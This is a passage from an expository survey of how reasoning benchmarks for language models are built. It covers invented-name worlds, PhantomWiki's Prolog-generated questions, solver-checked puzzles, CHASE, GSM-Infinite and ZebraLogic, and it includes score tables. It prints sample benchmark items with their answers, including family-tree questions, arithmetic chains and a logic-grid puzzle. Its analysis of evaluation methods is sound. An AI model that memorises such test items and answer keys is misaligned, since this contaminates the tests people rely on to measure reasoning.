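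Some names lost descriptive words as well as their link to a real entity. In one sample page, the writer Robert Silverberg becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, and his Hugo Award for Best Novella becomes "The Storyteller's Legacy". Even someone who had never heard of the Hugos could tell from the original name that the award is for fiction of a certain length. The Jewish Encyclopedia of Brockhaus and Efron becomes "Qylarans", which doesn't sound like a book. Such changes give an agent less to go on when choosing between links, so KA includes the effect of losing ordinary descriptive words along with the effect of losing remembered facts. This probably inflates the navigation gap, but it is hard to say by how much.

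Other imperfections have the opposite effect. The date shift changes only the year, so Silverberg and Quor were both born on 15 January, and Mumbai's twin changes rulers on the same days of the year as Mumbai. A strong model might recognise a page from these details. The guessing filter removes pages that one model could identify from a single page, but a better model, or one that reads several linked pages together, might identify more. The near-zero closed-book scores don't rule this out, because the model sees no pages in that condition. In the real-world version, at least one sample question, about the Kingdom of Bulgaria, asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the program failed to convert back.

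Models could also recall patterns of relations instead of names. General patterns, such as writers usually writing in their native language, help about equally in both worlds and mostly cancel out of KA. A specific pattern, such as an unusual combination of offices, prizes and family ties, might identify a real person under any name. That would raise the score in the invented world, so the gap would understate how much remembered facts help.

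The number of models is a lesser worry. Besides GPT-5-mini and Gemini, Gu and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on both tasks, and two versions of Kimi K2 on navigation. All six navigated better with real names, by 15.4 to 31.0 points when using links alone. All four models that answered questions scored higher with invented names when they had the needed pages, by 9 to 10 points for the two gpt-oss models. But every result comes from one pair of worlds, and none of the six models is close to the best available in late 2026.

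KA is also a net figure. Remembered facts can help on some questions and mislead on others, and if the two effects cancel, the gap is zero even though the model used its memory. A real-world score can also rise without better memory. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), language models trained only on generated problems, including ones about PhantomWiki's invented universes, improved on real-world questions, including those from SynthWorlds. The training taught them nothing about real people or places, so the improvement must have come from better use of facts and, for at least one small model, from learning the answer format.

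### A later study with the opposite result

*MemoReason* contains 1,200 questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with ten invented versions of each. Tighidet and colleagues replace the numbers as well as the names, using rules that keep the text coherent. For example, if an article lists fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and fifteen people checked them over about 200 hours, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs.

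Every model had the relevant text, so the test is comparable to the bottom row of the SynthWorlds table. All nine models still did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the replacements, their scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, lost 7.8. Its accuracy over all question types fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.78 times as many errors.

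A difference between models can't explain the conflict, because both gpt-oss models were run on both tests. With invented names, gpt-oss-20b gained 10.3 points of F1 in SynthWorlds and lost 7.0 points of accuracy on these *MemoReason* questions. Scoring may explain part of the conflict. F1 counts matching words, and real things often have several names. One SynthWorlds answer is "Russian Academy of Sciences", so a model that used the academy's older name, the St Petersburg Academy of Sciences, would lose points, while an invented academy has only the name given in the text. Tighidet and colleagues used a language model to accept answers that differed only in wording, so this problem doesn't lower their real-name scores.

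The texts also differ, since models have probably seen *MemoReason*'s original passages word for word in training, while a language model wrote the SynthWorlds pages from scratch. The changed numbers probably matter less, because eight of the nine models had their largest drops, of 8.1 to 15.7 points, on inference questions that are not mainly about numbers or dates. Researchers could check this by replacing only the names or only the numbers, which the *MemoReason* templates allow.

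On questions whose answers stay the same in every version, the changes in score ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. If unfamiliar names simply made a text harder to reason about, models should have done worse on these questions too. The results therefore suggest that part of the advantage on the other questions came from remembering the real answer, although the unchanging answers may also have been easier to guess.

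Tighidet and colleagues doubt that simple recall is the main problem, because when a model got an invented reasoning question wrong, it gave the answer to the real version only 1.0–3.2% of the time. But this test is weaker than it looks, because little in a text about Metronis would prompt a model to recall Vancouver. The model would therefore rarely give the real answer, even if it had relied on recall when the text said "Vancouver". A closed-book baseline on the real questions would be more direct evidence.

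The experiment with partial replacement fits the idea that memorised facts can also mislead a model. Accuracy fell as the share of invented entities rose to about half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A text that mixes familiar and invented names can contradict what a model has memorised about the familiar ones, which can't happen when every name is invented. Longer reasoning didn't remove the gap, which for gpt-oss-20b was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high.

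Other comparisons help separate the effect of unfamiliar names from that of missing knowledge. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced made-up personal names with common real ones that look familiar but don't identify anyone in particular. Scores rose for some languages and models and fell for others, so unfamiliar names may do little harm in themselves, at least on that task. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that hiding entities caused a large drop on RGB, a test of answering from retrieved documents, but hardly any on MuSR. Both tests have long inputs full of names, but MuSR's stories are fictional, so hiding the names removes almost no useful knowledge.

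Matched pairs also work for material other than facts about people and places. *LINGOLY-TOO* applies the idea to Linguistics Olympiad problems, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Experts changed the spelling of the words but kept the logic of the solution, so a model that already knows the language loses its advantage. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) extends the approach to scientific and financial analysis. For instance, an analyst can hide the company names in a dataset and see whether the model still reaches the same conclusions.

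## Guaranteeing that the prompt determines the answer

Invented names keep a model from recalling an answer, but they don't ensure that the facts in the prompt determine the answer. If the facts don't determine it, a model can reason perfectly and still be marked wrong. A well-posed instance must meet four requirements.

It must be solvable. This problem isn't, because its statements contradict one another:

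> Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ana.
>
> Who is the oldest?

If a prompt does not determine the answer, a wrong reply is no evidence about a model's reasoning. Some of the River Crossing puzzles in a much-discussed 2025 study had this fault.

The answer must also be unique, or else the scoring program must recognise every correct answer. Here either Ben or Cal could be the youngest, so a program that stores only "Ben" will mark some good replies wrong:

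> Ana is older than Ben. Ana is older than Cal.
>
> Who is the youngest?

Next, the prompt must contain everything the generator used to work out the answer, including its conventions. Suppose the stored answer to this problem is "one":

> Ida's parents are Jon and Kit. Jon's brother is Lev.
>
> How many uncles does Ida have?

Kit might have brothers who aren't in the prompt, and many people would count an aunt's husband as an uncle. The answer "one" is right only if the reader assumes that the list of relatives is complete and that uncles by marriage don't count.

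Finally, the text must match the underlying structure. If the structure records that Ana's mother is Bea, but a faulty template swaps the names, the stored answer "Bea" contradicts the text:

> Ana is the mother of Bea.
>
> Who is Ana's mother?

A solver can check that a problem has exactly one answer, because that depends only on the problem's formal structure. It can't detect an unstated convention or a swapped name, because it doesn't process the English text. Most mistakes that remain in carefully built generators are therefore in the text or the generator's code.

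### PhantomWiki from family tree to answer

PhantomWiki, a generator of fictional universes by Gong and colleagues, produces both the text and the answers from a single set of facts.

The program first builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, within limits such as a maximum number of children, until the universe has n people. First names depend on gender, and surnames follow the tree. Each pair of people then has the same fixed probability of being friends, so the friendships form an Erdős–Rényi random graph. The program also gives everyone a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.

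Each person gets a short article with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching". The article lists parents, siblings, children, spouse and friends, but not more distant relatives. These articles are the only part of the universe that the tested model can read.

The questions come from a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with longer strings. In simplified form, with a vertical bar for "or", the rules are:

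```
S  → Who is R?
R  → the RELATION of R′ | the person whose ATTRIBUTE is VALUE
R′ → R | NAME
```

Starting from S, the program can produce "Who is the RELATION of R′?", replace R′ with R, and apply the second rule again, which nests another relation inside the question. Other rules produce "What is the job of …?" and "How many brothers does … have?". With the recursion limit Gong and colleagues chose, the grammar yields 50 templates, the longest of which link eight or nine relations. The program then fills the slots with relations, names and hobbies from the universe.

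For every English template, the grammar also produces a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. A question that asks for "the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching" becomes

```
?- nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching").
```

The commas mean "and", and the query is easiest to read from the right. X1 is anyone whose hobby is birdwatching, X2 is a friend of X1, and Y is a nephew of X2. Prolog searches the universe and returns every Y for which some X1 and X2 satisfy all three conditions. The facts contain no nephews, so it also needs a rule:

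```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).
```

This means Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. Answering the question therefore takes four steps, the last two of which are implicit in the word "nephew": finding the birdwatchers, their friends, the friends' siblings, and the siblings' sons.

A question takes more work than its number of steps suggests when people share a hobby or have several friends. Suppose Alma and Bert are the only birdwatchers. Alma's friend is Cleo, and Bert's friends are Cleo and Dan. Cleo's sister Edith has a son, Finn, and Dan's brother Gus has no sons. Finn is the only nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, but a careful reader has to consult six articles to establish that. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, a later study by much of the same team, limited relationships to immediate family and friends and removed the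 "How many" questions, so that each extra level of difficulty would add one article to the chain and require no counting.

### Where the guarantee stops

Prolog returns every answer that follows from the facts and rules in its program. Whether a reader of the articles should reach the same answers depends partly on how terms are defined. For instance, the nephew rule excludes nephews by marriage, although ordinary English often includes them and the articles name husbands and wives.

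The family trees have to begin somewhere, so the oldest people in them have no recorded parents. One worked example in the prompt, about the grandmother of a character called Virgil Hackworth, states that Virgil's father "has no mother" and uses only his mother's side of the family. This is correct under the closed-world assumption because the articles name no mother for Virgil's father, though it would be absurd as biology. Gong and colleagues' prompts convey this assumption, and the meaning of words such as "cousin", only through worked examples. Their simplest prompt has no examples, so a model has to guess the conventions.

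The code can also be wrong. The change log for *phantom-wiki*, an early public release of the data by Kilian's Group, records a second fix for a bug that gave "nonsensical answers" to questions using Prolog's command for counting results. Such an error affects every question of the same type, so it does more damage than an isolated mistake, but it is also easier to notice, and one repair corrects all the affected questions.

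### What the 2025 experiment found

Gong and colleagues generated three universes of each size, ranging from 50 to 10,000 people. Each universe had 500 questions, ten for each template. Because a question can have several answers, they scored lists of names with F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the model's names that are correct and r is the share of the correct names that the model gave. If the correct answers are Finn and Hugo and the model replies "Finn", then p = 1, r = 0.5 and F1 is 67%.

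The team supplied the articles in three ways. In small universes, they could put every article in the prompt, and they either asked only for the answer or included worked examples that encouraged the model to write out its steps. They also tried retrieving the four articles most similar to the question. In the third approach, they ran each model as an agent that could search the articles and open them one at a time, for up to 50 steps. The table gives F1 in per cent for universes of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, in that order. The largest universe doesn't fit in the prompt, so the first two columns have only two scores each. To save money, the team ran most of the GPT-4o conditions on fewer universes.

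| Model | All articles, bare request | All articles, worked examples | Four retrieved articles, worked examples | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.4 / 18.3 | 52.4 / 19.7 | 16.1 / 9.6 / 8.0 | 5.5 / 3.6 / 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 / 16.8 | 50.7 / 41.0 | 14.1 / 7.3 / 7.0 | 38.7 / 37.4 / 36.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 28.5 / 17.4 | 34.6 / 25.2 | 13.4 / 7.9 / 5.3 | 30.9 / 27.0 / 23.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.6 / 11.6 | 48.4 / 26.0 | 20.0 / 11.5 / 8.7 | 35.8 / 35.6 / 30.9 |

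The worked examples helped a lot, but it isn't clear why. The bare request allowed only the answer, so three of the four models had to answer without written steps. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, writes its steps anyway, and it gained less than GPT-4o and Llama. The examples also explained the conventions. Adding a short list of definitions to the bare request would show how much of the gain came from explaining them.

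To isolate the effect of the number of steps, the team used only the 50-person universes. With all the articles in the prompt, or with an agent, scores were almost perfect on the easiest questions and fell steadily as the number of steps increased. F1 came close to zero at about 15 steps with all the articles in the prompt, and at about five with four retrieved articles. A single search helps little with "the nephew of the friend of David", because the friend's name isn't in the question. The team also plotted questions with only one correct answer separately, since longer lists of answers are harder to get fully right.

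To isolate the effect of corpus size, they kept to questions of ten steps or fewer and increased the number of people. Models that had to read everything in one prompt got worse as articles were added, while agents' scores fell much less. Over the full set of questions, GPT-4o's agent score fell by less than two points as the number of articles grew a hundredfold, presumably because opening an article by name is no harder in a large universe than in a small one.

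The two settings aren't completely independent, though. With about 600 hobbies, a universe of 50 people rarely has two birdwatchers, while one of 5,000 has about eight. Roughly half of the templates start from an attribute such as a hobby, so answering these questions in a larger universe also means following more branches and listing more names.

Readers should be most cautious about DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores. Gong and colleagues blame its poor results as an agent on weak tool use. They also capped every reply at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off some of its long chains of thought before it reached an answer.

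Later scores vary widely with the software around the model. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored 24.4% in a 500-person universe with an agent of the same basic design as the 2025 one, which had scored 35.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 38.1% with an agent that writes code, and 51.2% with the study's own agent, DOLORES, which splits a question into small parts and sends them to the model in separate calls. DOLORES depends on a few hand-written examples of how to split a question. Without them, its score with another model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 36.9% to 11.3%. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

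### Logic programs, simulators and constraint solvers

A logic program such as PhantomWiki's suits problems whose answers follow from facts by fixed rules. The program finds everything that follows, but the builder has to decide how to treat statements that neither follow from the facts nor contradict them.

A simulator, such as the one behind bAbI, suits stories in which things change. The story is always consistent, since its events happened in the simulation. The usual danger is that the simulator has information the reader lacks. If the text is "Ana picked up the ball. Ana went to the kitchen.", the simulator has a record of where the ball was at the start, but the reader can't work it out. The builder therefore has to restrict the questions to those that the printed events can answer.

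Puzzles with clues, such as sudoku or seating plans, need a constraint solver, which searches for arrangements that satisfy every clue. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal sit in a row, Ana isn't in the leftmost seat, and Ben is somewhere to the left of Cal. The solver finds the order Ben, Ana, Cal. To check that this is the only solution, the generator forbids it and runs the solver again. The solver now finds Ben, Cal, Ana, so the puzzle has more than one solution. The generator can discard the puzzle, or add a clue, such as that Ben and Cal are not neighbours, and repeat the check until the solver finds no second solution.

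Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, apply this kind of check to 44 tasks with 117 variations. The Easy Suite has 29 tasks such as arithmetic and counting, the Medium Suite has five families of number sequences, and the Hard Suite has ten puzzles such as sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi. They define a function V(s, p) that equals 1 if s is a correct solution to problem p and 0 if it isn't. The solution set is then

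S_p = {s : V(s, p) = 1}.

If S_p is empty, the program skips the problem. If it has one member, the answer is unique. If it has more, the program accepts any of them. The eight-queens puzzle, in which no two queens on a chessboard may attack each other, has 92 solutions, so a program with one stored arrangement would reject 91 correct replies. In the first version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues promised that every instance has a unique solution. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they promised a solution that is "unique or fully enumerated", which describes the method more accurately.

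Scoring often doesn't require a list of every solution. A map of 40 regions may have too many valid colourings to list, but a program can check a proposed colouring by comparing each region with its neighbours. A full list matters when the question asks for all the answers, as PhantomWiki's questions do.

Srivastava and colleagues compare their benchmark with four others that generate problems on demand. They report that only one of the four checks that each problem has a unique solution, and that none accepts several solutions. This probably makes the field look worse than it is, because some generators don't need the check. For example, if a generator computes an answer by adding numbers along a path, only one result is possible.

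Uniqueness also depends on the rules the solver uses. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if each term is double the last, but with 31 if the nth term is the maximum number of regions made by joining n points on a circle with straight lines. Sequence tasks like those in the Medium Suite therefore have a unique answer only if the prompt states the rule or limits the choice of rules.

BeyondBench also requires that the model have room to write the answer. If the expected length exceeds 85% of the model's output budget (the maximum number of tokens it may write), the program shrinks the problem by a fifth and tries again. This is fair to each model separately, but models with different budgets may get problems of different sizes, which would make their scores harder to compare.

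In the ICLR version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.21% on the Hard Suite, Qwen2.5-72B scored 33.37% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.16%. GPT-5 scored 71.81% with tools and 50.27% without them. A model that can run code can write its own solver, so the higher figure partly measures programming.

The first version's results suggest that a correct answer key isn't enough. The team recorded how often each model's replies were in the required format. On the Medium Suite, this figure is exactly 92.00% for most of the models, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to GPT-5. Such different models are unlikely to fail equally often by chance, so the cause is probably in some of the tasks or in the program that reads the replies. If that program also marks these replies wrong, no model can get full marks.

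### Templates and model-written text

Solvers can make it nearly certain that the answer key is correct, but the accompanying text is usually stiff. A model can write more natural text, but then the builder needs another way to make sure that the text and the answer agree, and most builders use a second model. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam et al., 2026) compares ten sources of training problems for agents. Six rely on a language model to judge or filter the material, two run code, one relies on people, and only PhantomEnvironments itself, which extends PhantomWiki, uses Prolog.

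Gong and colleagues didn't publish an error rate for the model-written articles they abandoned, so it's hard to tell whether a stronger model or a checking step would have been enough. One wrong sibling in an article could change the answers to many questions, since every chain through that person depends on it.

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, used model-written text and tried to control its errors. If a model writes a hard question and then answers it, either the question is within its ability or the answer is unreliable. To avoid this, their method, CHASE, builds each problem bottom-up from small parts that are easy to check.

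For the maths problems, a model starts with an existing school problem, say one whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. It writes a continuation, "Jill has thrice as many pens as Jack has now", and a new question whose answer is 12. Two other models solve the continuation with the 4 given, and the program discards it unless both get 12. The program then joins the two parts without the intermediate answer, so the solver has to work it out. Repeating this produces problems with up to eight linked parts. Each check covers only one short step, which the checking models can handle even if they would fail on the whole chain.

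CHASE also produces document questions and programming tasks. For the document questions, one model writes a question and an answer with several points, then similar questions whose answers serve as distractors, and then long documents that contain both the answer points and the distractors. A second model checks that every answer point appears and that no document contains another relevant point. For the programming tasks, CHASE runs a model-written solution against a model-written test. A passing test shows that the solution and the test agree, but both could be based on the same misreading of the English description.

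Patel and colleagues checked 100 problems of each type by hand and found errors in 6 document questions, 3 programming tasks and 7 maths problems. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for the maths problems could be between about 3% and 14%. When they prompted a model to make school maths problems harder without the stepwise checks, 34 of 100 were faulty, so the checks clearly help.

Selecting for hard problems probably raised these rates. To make the maths set harder, the team discarded about three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which cut the set from some 1,500 problems to 500. A problem with a wrong stored answer looks like one the model can't solve, so it nearly always stays in the set. If all the faulty problems stayed in, a rate of 7% in the final set corresponds to about 2% before selection. Anyone who builds a test by keeping the problems that models fail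 runs the same risk.

Scoring adds more uncertainty to the document questions. Their answers are lists of points in free text, so GPT-4o judges whether a reply includes every point and nothing irrelevant. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 91 of 100 replies. In one faulty problem, a generated document contained a relevant point that the stored answer lacked, so a model that included it would lose the mark. The questions also involve real places and institutions, such as one about starting a cheese-making business in Vermont that names the state's actual agencies. Memorised facts could therefore still help a model, even though the documents are new.

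Model-written text isn't always natural, either. In one CHASE maths problem, Harry and James go jogging for twelve hours before breakfast. Many sentences later, they add one rest session "for every 1/3 of the number of jogging sessions in their regimen". The stored answer is 8, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 12 because it misread this as one rest for every three sessions. The error is better evidence of odd wording than of weak arithmetic. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their problems are hard to parse even when they are correct.

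Templates are also cheaper and faster. The three CHASE sets, which total 1,671 problems, cost about $290 in model fees and took many hours of computing. PhantomWiki generates a universe of 1,000 people and its questions in under three seconds.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* describes a choice between simple text that a program can verify completely and richer text that it can't. A builder can accept more uncertainty about the answers when models do poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the fifteen models that Patel and colleagues tested on the maths problems, got 65.4%. If 7% of the stored answers are wrong, they account for at most a fifth of its failures, and the ranking of models is probably still about right. A model that solved every problem with a correct stored answer would score about 93%, and telling its failures from those of a slightly weaker model would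 require rechecking the problems by hand.

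## What a difficulty setting changes

Even with a perfect answer key, a score of 60% means little unless one knows how hard the problems were. Most of the generators described so far have a setting that makes problems harder, but "harder" has at least four meanings:

- Structural difficulty is the number of steps, objects or rules in a problem. A difficulty parameter changes this directly.
- Computing cost is the amount of work that the best known algorithm needs.
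- Solve rate is how often particular models answer correctly.
- Human difficulty is how long people take and how often they go wrong.

The four usually rise together, so it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for which they grow at very different rates. It fills a square grid with numbers, and the task is to find the route with the lowest total from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down. The side of the grid is the difficulty level plus two, so between level 1 and level 5 the number of possible routes grows from 6 to 924. But the standard algorithm works out the lowest total for reaching each cell from the totals for the cells above and to the left, so its work grows only from 9 cells to 49. A person who knows this method can solve the largest grid with a pencil in a few minutes,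 but without it may try one route after another and never be sure of having found the best.

Human difficulty also depends on the conditions, as the gap between hurried crowd workers and unhurried annotators on CLUTRR's family stories showed.

### Counting the steps in a small problem

Structural difficulty sounds like the easiest of the four to measure, since the generator built the structure. A short arithmetic problem shows what can go wrong:

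> A = 3. B = A + 4. C = 2 × B. D = C − A. What is D?

B is 7, C is 14 and D is 11. Finding D takes three operations, and each needs the result of the one before, so the reasoning depth is three. Suppose the generator adds "E = 5 × C". The text is longer and has one more variable, but finding D still takes three operations. A difficulty label based on the number of statements would rise from four to five, though the reasoning required is the same.

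Suppose the last relation is D = C × 0 instead. The generator has still built a chain from A through B and C to D, and if it counts the links, it will label the problem as three steps deep. But anything times zero is zero, so a model can find D in one step without working out B or C. A correct answer would then look like evidence of three-step reasoning. Reasoning depth therefore has to mean the number of dependent steps in the shortest derivation, however the generator built the problem.

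"Shortest" in turn depends on which steps count. In the original problem, C − A equals 2(A + 4) − A, which simplifies to A + 8, so anyone who does the algebra first needs only one addition to get 11. Few people would call it a one-step problem, because the algebra is work too. A builder therefore has to list the permitted steps, such as doing one arithmetic operation on known numbers or replacing a product with zero when one factor is zero, and measure depth against that list.

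Depth also differs from the number of operations. If B = A + 4, C = A + 5 and D = B + C, there are still three operations, but B and C don't depend on each other, so the depth is two. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to questions about long documents in *Beyond Context Length*. To say which of two films came out first, a model has to look up two release years and compare them. They count reading a fact as a step, but the lookups can happen in either order, so the question has a depth of two.

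For real documents, somebody has to judge what the reasoning steps are. Qin and colleagues had one language model reconstruct the reasoning behind 6,550 questions and had a second model do the same. The two gave the same depth in only 65.6% of cases. A generator can compute depth from each problem's structure, which is one of the main advantages of generated problems. Qin and colleagues then tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With context length and the spread of the evidence held constant, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of depth lowered the expected score by 1.6 percentage points, about as much as the same move in context length. Errors in the depth labels probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

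### GSM-Infinite: word problems from a graph

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates problems of the kind that runs from A to D. Its name, also written GSM-Infinite, refers to GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths problems. Only 26 of GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems take exactly eight operations, which is too few to measure a model's accuracy at that level, whereas a generator can produce as many as needed.

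The program first draws a random computational graph, in which each node is a quantity and arrows run from each quantity to those calculated from it. It then picks one node as the question and lists, in order, everything that node depends on. The difficulty parameter is the number of operations in this calculation. Zhou and colleagues describe the calculation as the shortest solution path. It leaves out irrelevant quantities such as E, and it never multiplies by zero because the program requires every quantity on the path to be positive. But it doesn't account for simplifications like A + 8, so the operation count is an upper limit on the work needed.

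Templates turn the graph into a story about animals in zoos, teachers in school districts or awards at film festivals. The story leaves some operations unstated. For example, to find the total number of animals in a zoo, a model has to add up the number of each species, and the prompt has to specify that there are no animals other than those mentioned. "Medium" problems leave only additions and subtractions unstated. "Hard" problems also leave multiplications and divisions unstated, through quantities such as the average number of newborns per adult penguin. A third set, "Symbolic", has no story, only statements such as "v1235 equals v1468 plus 1".

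The program makes noise by extending the graph. It adds quantities calculated from the existing ones, as E is calculated from C, but no arrow runs from the noise back to the original graph, so the answer can't change. The irrelevant sentences are about the same zoos and animals as the relevant ones, which makes them much harder to filter out than padding about the colour of the sky. A retrieval system that easily discarded ordinary padding couldn't separate the relevant sentences from the irrelevant ones. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't limit the size or sign of the numbers in the noise, and they noticed that strange values sometimes confused the models.

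They tested 18 models on problems without noise. The table gives results for six of them on the Hard set.

| Model | Accuracy first below 50% at | Accuracy first below 10% at | Average accuracy up to 30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 operations | more than 130 | 94.3% |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94.2% |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 50.6% |
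| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 21.9% |

The first two rows show why an adjustable test is useful. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini would have tied on a fixed test with at most 30 operations per problem, and only longer problems show that one can handle about 30 more operations than the other.

Accuracy typically stayed near 100% for a while, dropped steeply and then levelled off near zero. Zhou and colleagues found that a sigmoid curve fitted this pattern well. In its simplest form, accuracy at n operations is

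accuracy(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

where m is the number of operations at which accuracy is 50% and k is how steeply it falls. For three models of very different strength on Medium problems, the fit explained more than 98% of the variation. This is less informative than it sounds, since almost any smooth fall from near 100% to near zero resembles a sigmoid. The team also took the decline as a sign of fundamental limitations in language models. The table fits a more modest reading, that each model has its own limit, because the halfway point ranges from 6 operations to 100.

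The difficulty of these problems depends on more than the number of operations. Half of them are "reverse" problems, which state a total and ask for one of its parts. In the Medium set, 17 of the 18 models did worse on reverse problems than on other problems with the same number of operations, and 13 did in the Hard set. The models may have found it harder to set up an equation and work backwards than to calculate quantities in the order the story introduces them.

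### What repeated attempts add

Zhou and colleagues also studied what happens when a model gets many attempts at each problem. They collected 256 replies per problem from small models, on 80 problems at each level. If p is the share of correct replies to a problem, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Every doubling of N raised the overall score by about the same amount, so steady improvement required exponentially more computing. The gains were largest on problems with few operations and shrank gradually as the number of operations rose. The formula helps explain why extra attempts do so little for the hardest problems. Ten attempts raise the chance of success from 10% to 65% on a problem that one attempt solves 10% of the time, but only from 0.1% to 1% on a much harder one.

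This result nearly follows from the sigmoid. Well beyond the halfway point, p falls roughly as e^(−k(n − m)). A model with N attempts will usually succeed until p drops to about 1/N, which happens when n is about m + (ln N)/k. Doubling the number of attempts therefore extends the model's range by a fixed (ln 2)/k operations, if problems at the same level are about equally hard for it. So the two findings are not independent evidence of a limit. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the correct reply among the N, but a user who doesn't know the answer often can't.

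### GSM-Infinite in 2026

In March 2026, Xie, Zhao and colleagues reported GSM-Infinite scores of 87.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 47.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.2 for Qwen3-32B in *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*. They gave each model a single score out of 100, while Zhou and colleagues added up accuracy over all operation counts, so we can't use these numbers to work out how many more operations Gemini 3 Pro can manage than DeepSeek-R1. This problem is common with adjustable tests, because two groups can both report a "GSM-Infinite score" after testing models at quite different settings.

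The difficulty setting can change which model scores highest. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored highest with contexts under 32,000 tokens, but its score fell substantially at 64,000 and 128,000. MiMo-V2-Flash's score declined very little between 16,000 and 128,000.

### ZebraLogic: the size of a puzzle and the work of solving it

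In GSM-Infinite, a solver can always work out the next quantity from the ones before. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, use logic-grid puzzles, in which it may be necessary to make an assumption, follow its consequences and back up if they lead to a contradiction. Here is one of their smaller puzzles in different words:

> Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1, 2 and 3, from left to right. One drinks milk, one water and one tea. One likes photography, one cooking and one gardening. Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, who is not in house 2. Neither Arnold nor the photographer lives in house 1.

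The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so Eric can't be in house 1. He isn't in house 2 either, so he is in house 3, and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2, which leaves Peter in house 1 with the tea. Eric must be the photographer, so Peter is the gardener.

Lin and colleagues' first measure of difficulty is the size of the search space, which is the number of ways to fill in the grid without using the clues. With N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby, there are (N!)^M possible grids. The puzzle above has (3!)^3 = 216, and one with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10^17. The number of cells is a poor guide to the size of the search space. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 1,296 possible grids and one with four houses and three attributes has 13,824, although both have twelve cells.

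In the solution above, each clue led directly to the next conclusion, so there was no need to check the 216 grids one by one. To measure how much trial and error a puzzle needs, the team ran it through Z3, a widely used solver, and counted conflicts, which are the points where Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. They averaged the count over 32 runs. Zero conflicts usually means that a solver can reach the answer by simple forward steps, however large the grid. The count depends on how Z3 searches, so it estimates the work for one good program and is a weaker guide to the work for a person or a language model.

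The puzzle type is also NP-complete, which in practice means that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method solves every such puzzle quickly as the grid grows. This concerns the worst cases at very large sizes, and no puzzle in ZebraLogic seriously challenges a conventional solver. To make each puzzle, the generator starts with a finished grid and every clue that is true of it, then removes clues one at a time, calling a solver after each removal to confirm that only one solution remains.

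The test has 1,000 puzzles, with 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. The team counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right.

| Model | Under 10^3 grids | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
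| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |

The figures for o1 are slightly inflated because the team ran it three times and kept the best result, but the gap between the two reasoning models and the rest is far too large for that to explain. Giving an ordinary model more attempts helped less. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 69.1% of the puzzles at least once, but only 7.0% of the largest ones. When the team chose the final answer by majority vote among 32 attempts, without using the answer key, GPT-4o scored 38.0%.

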